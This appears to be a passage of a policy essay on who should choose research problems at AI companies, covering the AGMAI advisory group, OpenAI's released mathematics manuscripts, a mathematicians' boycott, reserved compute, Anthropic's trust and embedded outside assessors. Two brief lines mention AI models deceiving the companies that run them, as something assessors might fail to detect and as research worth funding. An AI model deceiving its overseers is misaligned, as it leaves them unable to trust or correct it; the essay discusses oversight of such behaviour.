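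One success is still weak evidence about managers in general. OpenAI also backed a robotics team, which it later closed. Google's researchers invented the transformer, the design these language models depend on, and Google had far more computing power than OpenAI, but its managers were slower to make the same bet. If ten companies back ten different approaches, the managers who chose the most successful one will look brilliant even if all of them were guessing.

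The models' later achievements, including their part in Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, show that most specialists badly underestimated where this line of work would lead. But the survey asked about existing techniques, and today's models also rely on newer forms of reinforcement learning, so these achievements do not quite refute the majority's view. Both groups had self-interested reasons for their beliefs. If scale was what mattered, academics' skills could become less valuable and the best experiments could exceed their budgets, while a company that could raise billions stood to gain.

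### Where each group tends to choose better

The evidence supports fairly specific expectations about who should choose what to research. The expectations in the first four rows of the table are based on measurements, mostly in medicine, and the others are conjectures.

| Situation | Who tends to choose better | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting good projects from bad within a specialty | Experts close to the work, despite their bias | Measured by Li at the NIH |
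| A field that one eminent person dominates | Experts from other fields | Measured by Azoulay and colleagues, but other fields may lose |
| Long projects that may well fail | Experts with secure funding | Measured at HHMI, but money and prestige may explain part of it |
| Ideas that divide the reviewers | A technically expert manager, or at least no worse a one | Measured at ARPA-E, short-term results only |
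| One very expensive bet on which experts disagree | A manager who understands the field and can pay for it | Conjecture, mainly from the bet on scale |
| Questions whose value only specialists can see, such as new definitions | Experts | Conjecture |
| Harms that fall on people outside the organisation | Someone who does not profit from the answer | Conjecture, with some support from research on sponsorship |

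Only the ARPA-E and NIH fellowship studies compare managers' choices with those of expert reviewers, and both concern public agencies. Managers there may be timid or badly informed, but they do not profit if a project sells, whereas managers at AI companies often own shares whose value depends on what they choose. No one has yet given a company's managers and a panel of outside experts the same list of projects and compared how their choices turned out.

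Among the decisions AI companies make, the case for managers is strongest in dividing compute among experiments on AI itself, because the managers know the subject, the bets are large, and the experts disagree. The case is weaker for safety research, where an unwelcome result could delay a product. The ARPA-E result offers little support for managers in mathematics, because few of them know the subject as well as ARPA-E's directors know theirs.

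## Arrangements that give experts more say

Few managers at AI companies know much mathematics, so giving mathematicians more say ought to improve the choice of problems. Mathematicians, companies and governments have tried or proposed several ways to do this. Each gives experts a different decision, and in most a company can take that decision back.

### Nine advisers without a vote

AGMAI, the independent advisory group, can only make recommendations. Its nine members are unpaid and receive technical, legal and communications support from the Institute for Advanced Study, a research centre in Princeton. One member, the Fields medallist Martin Hairer, writes in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* (2026) that the members have signed nothing that limits what they say in public, apart from ordinary confidentiality requirements.

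Hairer gives four reasons for joining. Mathematicians could hardly go on complaining about how companies publish results if they refused to say how the companies could do better. Ignoring the companies would not reduce AI's effect on mathematics. Refusing to join would have let OpenAI portray mathematicians as out of touch. Finally, he had signed the medallists' declaration, which called on companies to address these issues urgently, so he thought it would be hypocritical to turn down the first chance to talk to them.

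He admits that the nine are not a representative sample of mathematicians, that companies can ignore them, and that companies will try to use their advice for publicity. None of the nine is a student or early in a career, though the Leiden group thinks AI threatens those people most. Commenting on Hairer's post, Jerome Buzzi doubted that the advice would be useful, because companies that wanted to meet academic standards could easily have hired mathematicians to help. OpenAI already employed mathematicians, so ignorance was probably not the main problem. But published advice also gives outsiders a standard for judging a company, unlike private advice from its staff.

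AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) appeared on 29 September, eight days after OpenAI announced the group. More than 600 people had replied to AGMAI's request for views, and a "clear plurality" of them, possibly less than half, supported the recommendations. AGMAI recommends that a mathematician who fully understands an AI-generated proof publish it and give talks on it in the usual way. Most of the advice is about proofs that nobody yet understands. OpenAI published its 722 manuscripts a week later, so readers can compare what the company did with the advice.

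| AGMAI's request | OpenAI's response in October |
|---|---|
| Stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders cannot use | Declined |
| Cite related ideas and write each proof as a normal paper | Released many papers that experts found hard to read, and promised to improve |
| Use a repository that no AI company controls | Used its own GitHub repository while looking for an alternative |
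| Disclose the prompts, a summary of the reasoning, the time and the cost for each result | Gave ten summaries of reasoning and estimates of compute |
| Formalise proofs as far as possible | Provided complete Lean proofs for 42 percent of results and promised more |
| Explain how the problems were chosen and how many similar ones the model failed to solve | Gave the number of attempts but did not explain the choice |
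| Fund work on understanding the results, through existing non-profit institutions | Promised workshops, then pledged $5 million to a joint fund |

OpenAI accepted most requests about publication, at least in part, but refused the only one that would have changed what its models work on. TechSpot reported that OpenAI said it had to keep evaluating internal models on mathematics to develop tools for the field. AGMAI probably improved the October release a little. That release said how many problems OpenAI had tried, which the company had not disclosed in August, though Willison had pointed out the omission before AGMAI existed.

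OpenAI's $5 million is part of $15 million of initiatives that the Simons Foundation (2026), a private funder of science, announced on 15 October to help mathematicians adapt to AI. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Pledges $5 Million for Mathematicians Reviewing AI Research* (2026), the foundation, OpenAI and Anthropic are jointly providing the money and other resources, which will support mathematicians who evaluate AI-produced research. OpenAI's share comes to about $13,400 for each of the 372 problems in its October release. That might pay a junior researcher for two or three months, which seems low for results that specialists may need years to absorb.

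Later that month OpenAI gave outside experts slightly more say. *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, which announced the local smoothing proof and two other results, described OpenAI's manuscripts as a form of raw research data. OpenAI had asked outside experts to act as "shepherds" who organise groups to understand the results, and they advised a different release strategy for each result. The shepherds could influence what happened to a theorem after the model had proved it. But OpenAI had approached them itself, and AGMAI had asked for the mathematical community to lead the work of understanding, without direction from AI companies.

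AGMAI could take on a real decision without much work. If its nine members divided 4,000 proposed problems among themselves and spent five minutes on each, they would each need about 37 hours, and a company could wait that long. The greater danger is that nine people would decide for the whole of mathematics, and Li's study of NIH reviewers suggests they would favour work close to their own. A panel's bad judgments would do less damage if it could postpone a problem but not forbid it, and if its members changed every year.

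In Capucci's (2026) summary, the group believes companies would help mathematics more by giving all mathematicians equitable access to frontier models. Each mathematician could then set her own agenda, without needing a panel to represent her. The company could still withdraw access at any time.

### The call to stop working with OpenAI

On 7 October, the day after the release, the Association for Human Mathematics (AHM) urged mathematicians to "discontinue their work with OpenAI" (*Statements*, 2026). It accused the company of ignoring the central premise of AGMAI's advice while claiming legitimacy from the group. This was close to the misuse Hairer had predicted. AHM went too far in accusing OpenAI of "total disregard" for scientific norms, since the company had followed some of the advice.

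By 21 October AHM had 1,008 members, 654 of whom did their research without AI, according to Actu Alt Plus' *Pourquoi 1 008 mathématiciens refusent l'IA d'OpenAI* (2026). *Plus de mille mathématiciens s'engagent à ne pas utiliser l'IA*, a report from the French site Developpez.com, describes pledges not to work for AI companies and to avoid using their models in research. No company can undo such a pledge, because it depends only on the people who make it, but it gives them no say in what the models do next.

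Mathematicians have used a boycott successfully before. In January 2012 Gowers announced that he would no longer publish in or referee for the journals of Elsevier, a large academic publisher, and thousands of researchers joined him. Within about five weeks Elsevier dropped its support for a US bill to limit free access to publicly funded research, and it later cut some prices. Elsevier depended on academics for articles and unpaid refereeing. OpenAI obtained most of its October results from a single prompt each, so it can keep producing results without mathematicians. But it still needs them to explain the results and persuade others that they matter, and a large boycott would make both harder.

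Refusal also puts the people who choose it at a disadvantage. A young mathematician who avoids AI competes for jobs with others who use it, and the companies hear only from her more sympathetic colleagues. Two weeks after AHM's appeal, 32 mathematicians from universities, government and industry met at Harvard and took nearly the opposite position. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends lasting partnerships with industry, "guided by the mathematics community". It also asks the profession to preserve ways of contributing that do not require AI tools, which would make refusal easier.

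The Harvard group's firmest proposals concern decisions that mathematicians already control. It wants departments to give credit for turning a verified AI proof into readable mathematics, and for independent proofs and partial progress that an AI result has overtaken. Departments can start without any company's agreement, though they can also quietly stop. The group concedes that the changes may put more work on faculty for a while.

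### Reserved time and computing power

Researchers in a company gain a real choice if managers set aside resources for projects the researchers select. Before its 2004 share sale, Google told investors that it encouraged employees to spend 20 percent of their time on their own ideas, and it credited the practice with Google News and an advertising product. By 2013, engineers told the news site Quartz that they needed their managers' approval to use this time. Others said the practice survived only as extra work on top of a full week. Google chose which successes to mention, so these examples do not show whether free time produced more than assigned work would have.

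A manager can quietly end such an arrangement by giving people too much other work. Computing power is just as easy to take back, as OpenAI's superalignment team discovered. A more durable promise would state a fixed number of chip-hours and the dates researchers would receive them, because without a definite quantity no one can prove that the company broke its word. It would also let the board or an outside body check delivery.

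Even a small reserve would be large by academic standards. One percent of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026 is about $89 million, six times the size of the Simons initiative. If customers were waiting for all of that computing power, reserving it could cost the company nearly $500 million in revenue, at roughly $5.50 in sales per dollar of computing for customers. Managers would therefore be tempted to take the reserve back when computing power was scarcest. The reserve would also go to the company's own researchers, who would probably use most of it for AI research, so mathematicians elsewhere would gain little.

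### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no financial stake in the company, chooses most of the company's directors but does not choose its projects. Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026) reports that a single share, held through a company owned by the seven co-founders, carries 50.1 percent of the vote on almost everything else. The founders lose that control if the number of them in the holding company stays below three for 90 days. The trust's power has no end date but can be amended.

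A board can replace a chief executive who neglects safety research, and the threat of removal may be enough to change the executive's mind. But a board does not normally decide which experiments get chips, let alone which theorems a model attempts. The trustees are also not chosen mainly for their domain expertise. The five trustees Anthropic named in 2023 included the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, but most of the others ran organisations working on global health, philanthropy or public policy. The trust therefore reduces the influence of people who profit from the company more than it increases the influence of scientists.

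No public record shows Anthropic's trust changing a research decision, and OpenAI's history gives some reason to doubt that it could. In November 2023 the board of OpenAI's controlling non-profit removed Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and the board took him back within five days. The directors had formal authority, but they could not use it against a manager whom employees and investors supported. Anthropic's trustees would face the same difficulty if they opposed the founders.

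The founders' votes may do more than the trust to protect unprofitable research, because outside shareholders cannot vote the founders out for spending heavily on long-term goals. AT&T's monopoly once gave Bell Labs similar protection. Several of the founders are scientists, so this arrangement gives some experts lasting control. But shareholders also have little power to correct founders who neglect research that other experts consider important.

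### Assessors inside the companies

Outside assessors now work inside both Anthropic and OpenAI to examine risks. They do not set the research agenda, and their published terms give them no authority to choose a project or move computing power to it.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published in October, describes giving six METR staff employee-like access and compares them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

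The assessors gain the right to look and, mostly, to report. Their findings could affect the research agenda indirectly. If METR found that a company could not tell when a model was deceiving it, managers would have more trouble explaining why they had not funded work on detecting deception. But the companies invited the assessors and could presumably decline to renew the arrangements, and an organisation that depends on access may soften its criticism to keep it.

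The arrangements are too new to have produced results, but there is some evidence from banking. US supervisors give extra attention to the largest banks in each district. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) compared these banks with similar ones in other districts and found that they held less risky loans and were about as profitable. But a 2009 review by David Beim of Columbia University, commissioned by the New York Federal Reserve, found that its supervisors were too deferential to the banks they oversaw. Bank examiners also have legal powers that METR lacks, so even the encouraging result may not carry over.

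### Public computing power and independent laboratories

When a computer is public, the scientists who apply to use it choose the research problems, or the panels and officials who select among those scientists do. New York State's Empire AI consortium runs one for researchers in the state, and the Simons Foundation's *Funding Opportunity Available for Empire AI Projects* (2026) offers support for projects on it. Empire AI's backers had promised about $500 million in public and private money by 2025. Britain's Isambard-AI, which opened fully in 2025, has 5,448 AI chips and cost £225 million, or about $300 million.

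Anthropic spent roughly $49 million a day on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. At that rate, it spends the equivalent of Isambard-AI's whole cost in about six days and Empire AI's funding in about ten. This comparison slightly overstates the gap, because a public machine runs for years after its owner has paid for it. But hundreds of research groups share these machines, so no single group can come close to training a frontier model.

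The Department of Energy's Genesis Mission brings together 17 national laboratories with universities and companies, and aims to double the productivity and impact of American research, according to OpenAI's *Advancing the next era of national science*. OpenAI has a formal role in the mission. If public money pays for work on a company's models, scientists may choose the questions while the company still controls which models they can use. The government can also change the mission's priorities or cut its budget.

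The laboratories that the Leiden Declaration proposes would be more independent because they would take no money or direction from industry. Running a model would not be their main expense. Leech and colleagues roughly estimate a cost of $100 to $1,000 per result, so attempting 4,000 problems would cost between $400,000 and $4 million if failures cost about as much as successes. The Simons money could cover that several times over, but an independent laboratory could not afford to train a frontier model.

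Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre trained an open model, Apertus, in 2025. Its larger version has 70 billion weights, which is small compared with the leading models. A laboratory that insisted on complete independence would have to use a model like this, and it would solve hard problems later than the companies, if at all. The Leiden group would accept such a delay, but someone waiting for a medical application might not. A laboratory that rented a company's model would get results sooner but would depend on the company's terms. Under either plan, the scientists running the laboratory might favour their own specialities.

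### Prizes and purchase commitments

A funder can leave the decision with managers but pay them to choose differently. In the earlier example, a company that gave publicity half the weight scored famous problem A at 6 and the scientifically better problem B at 4.5. The company would choose B if a prize for it were worth more than 3 points of publicity to the company. If publicity had 80 percent of the weight, the prize would have to be worth more than 6.75 points, so the most commercial companies are the most expensive to redirect.

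A medal may be a better prize than money. Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas (2012), in *Inducement Prizes and Innovation*, studied a century of farm machinery competitions held by the Royal Agricultural Society of England. The prizes attracted entries and seem to have led to more patents, and medals had more effect than cash. An AI company that wants publicity could well respond more to medals too. OpenAI allegedly spent $15 million on Navier–Stokes, which would make little sense as an attempt to win $1 million.

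A purchase commitment rewards supply as well as discovery. In 2009 five governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion to buying vaccines for poor countries against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. Under this advance market commitment, manufacturers agreed to sell doses for ten years at no more than $3.50 each. The target was 200 million doses a year, and a manufacturer that promised a given percentage of the target received the same percentage of the $1.5 billion as a bonus. A company that promised 30 million doses a year, or 15 percent of the target, could earn a bonus of $225 million. Spread over the 300 million doses it would sell in ten years, the bonus would raise its maximum average price from $3.50 to $4.25.

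Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020), in *Advance Market Commitments*, report that companies developed three vaccines and that more than 150 million children received them, saving an estimated 700,000 lives. Donors might have bought many of those doses anyway. A fairer test compares the pneumococcal vaccine, which had a commitment, with the rotavirus vaccine, which did not. Poor countries caught up with the world's average coverage almost five years sooner for the pneumococcal vaccine. This compares only two vaccines, and Kremer helped develop the idea of such commitments.

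The first two manufacturers already had their vaccines in late development when the donors made the commitment, so the programme is better evidence that a guaranteed market expands production than that it starts new research. Critics such as Médecins Sans Frontières complained that much of the subsidy went to Pfizer and GlaxoSmithKline, which could already sell their vaccines at high prices in rich countries. But the commitment was legally binding, so a manufacturer could build a factory without worrying that the donors would change their minds at the next budget.

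A foundation could make a similar promise for work that AI companies neglect, such as a clear account of an unreadable proof or a method that reliably detects deception in models. It would have to say in advance what it would pay for, which is hard because understanding, unlike a vaccine, has no technical standard to meet. A company paid per explanation could produce thousands that nobody wanted. The foundation could withhold part of the payment for a few years and release it only if mathematicians had used the explanation in teaching or further research. It would still need experts to judge that use, and its choice of judges would largely determine which kinds of mathematics the money supported.
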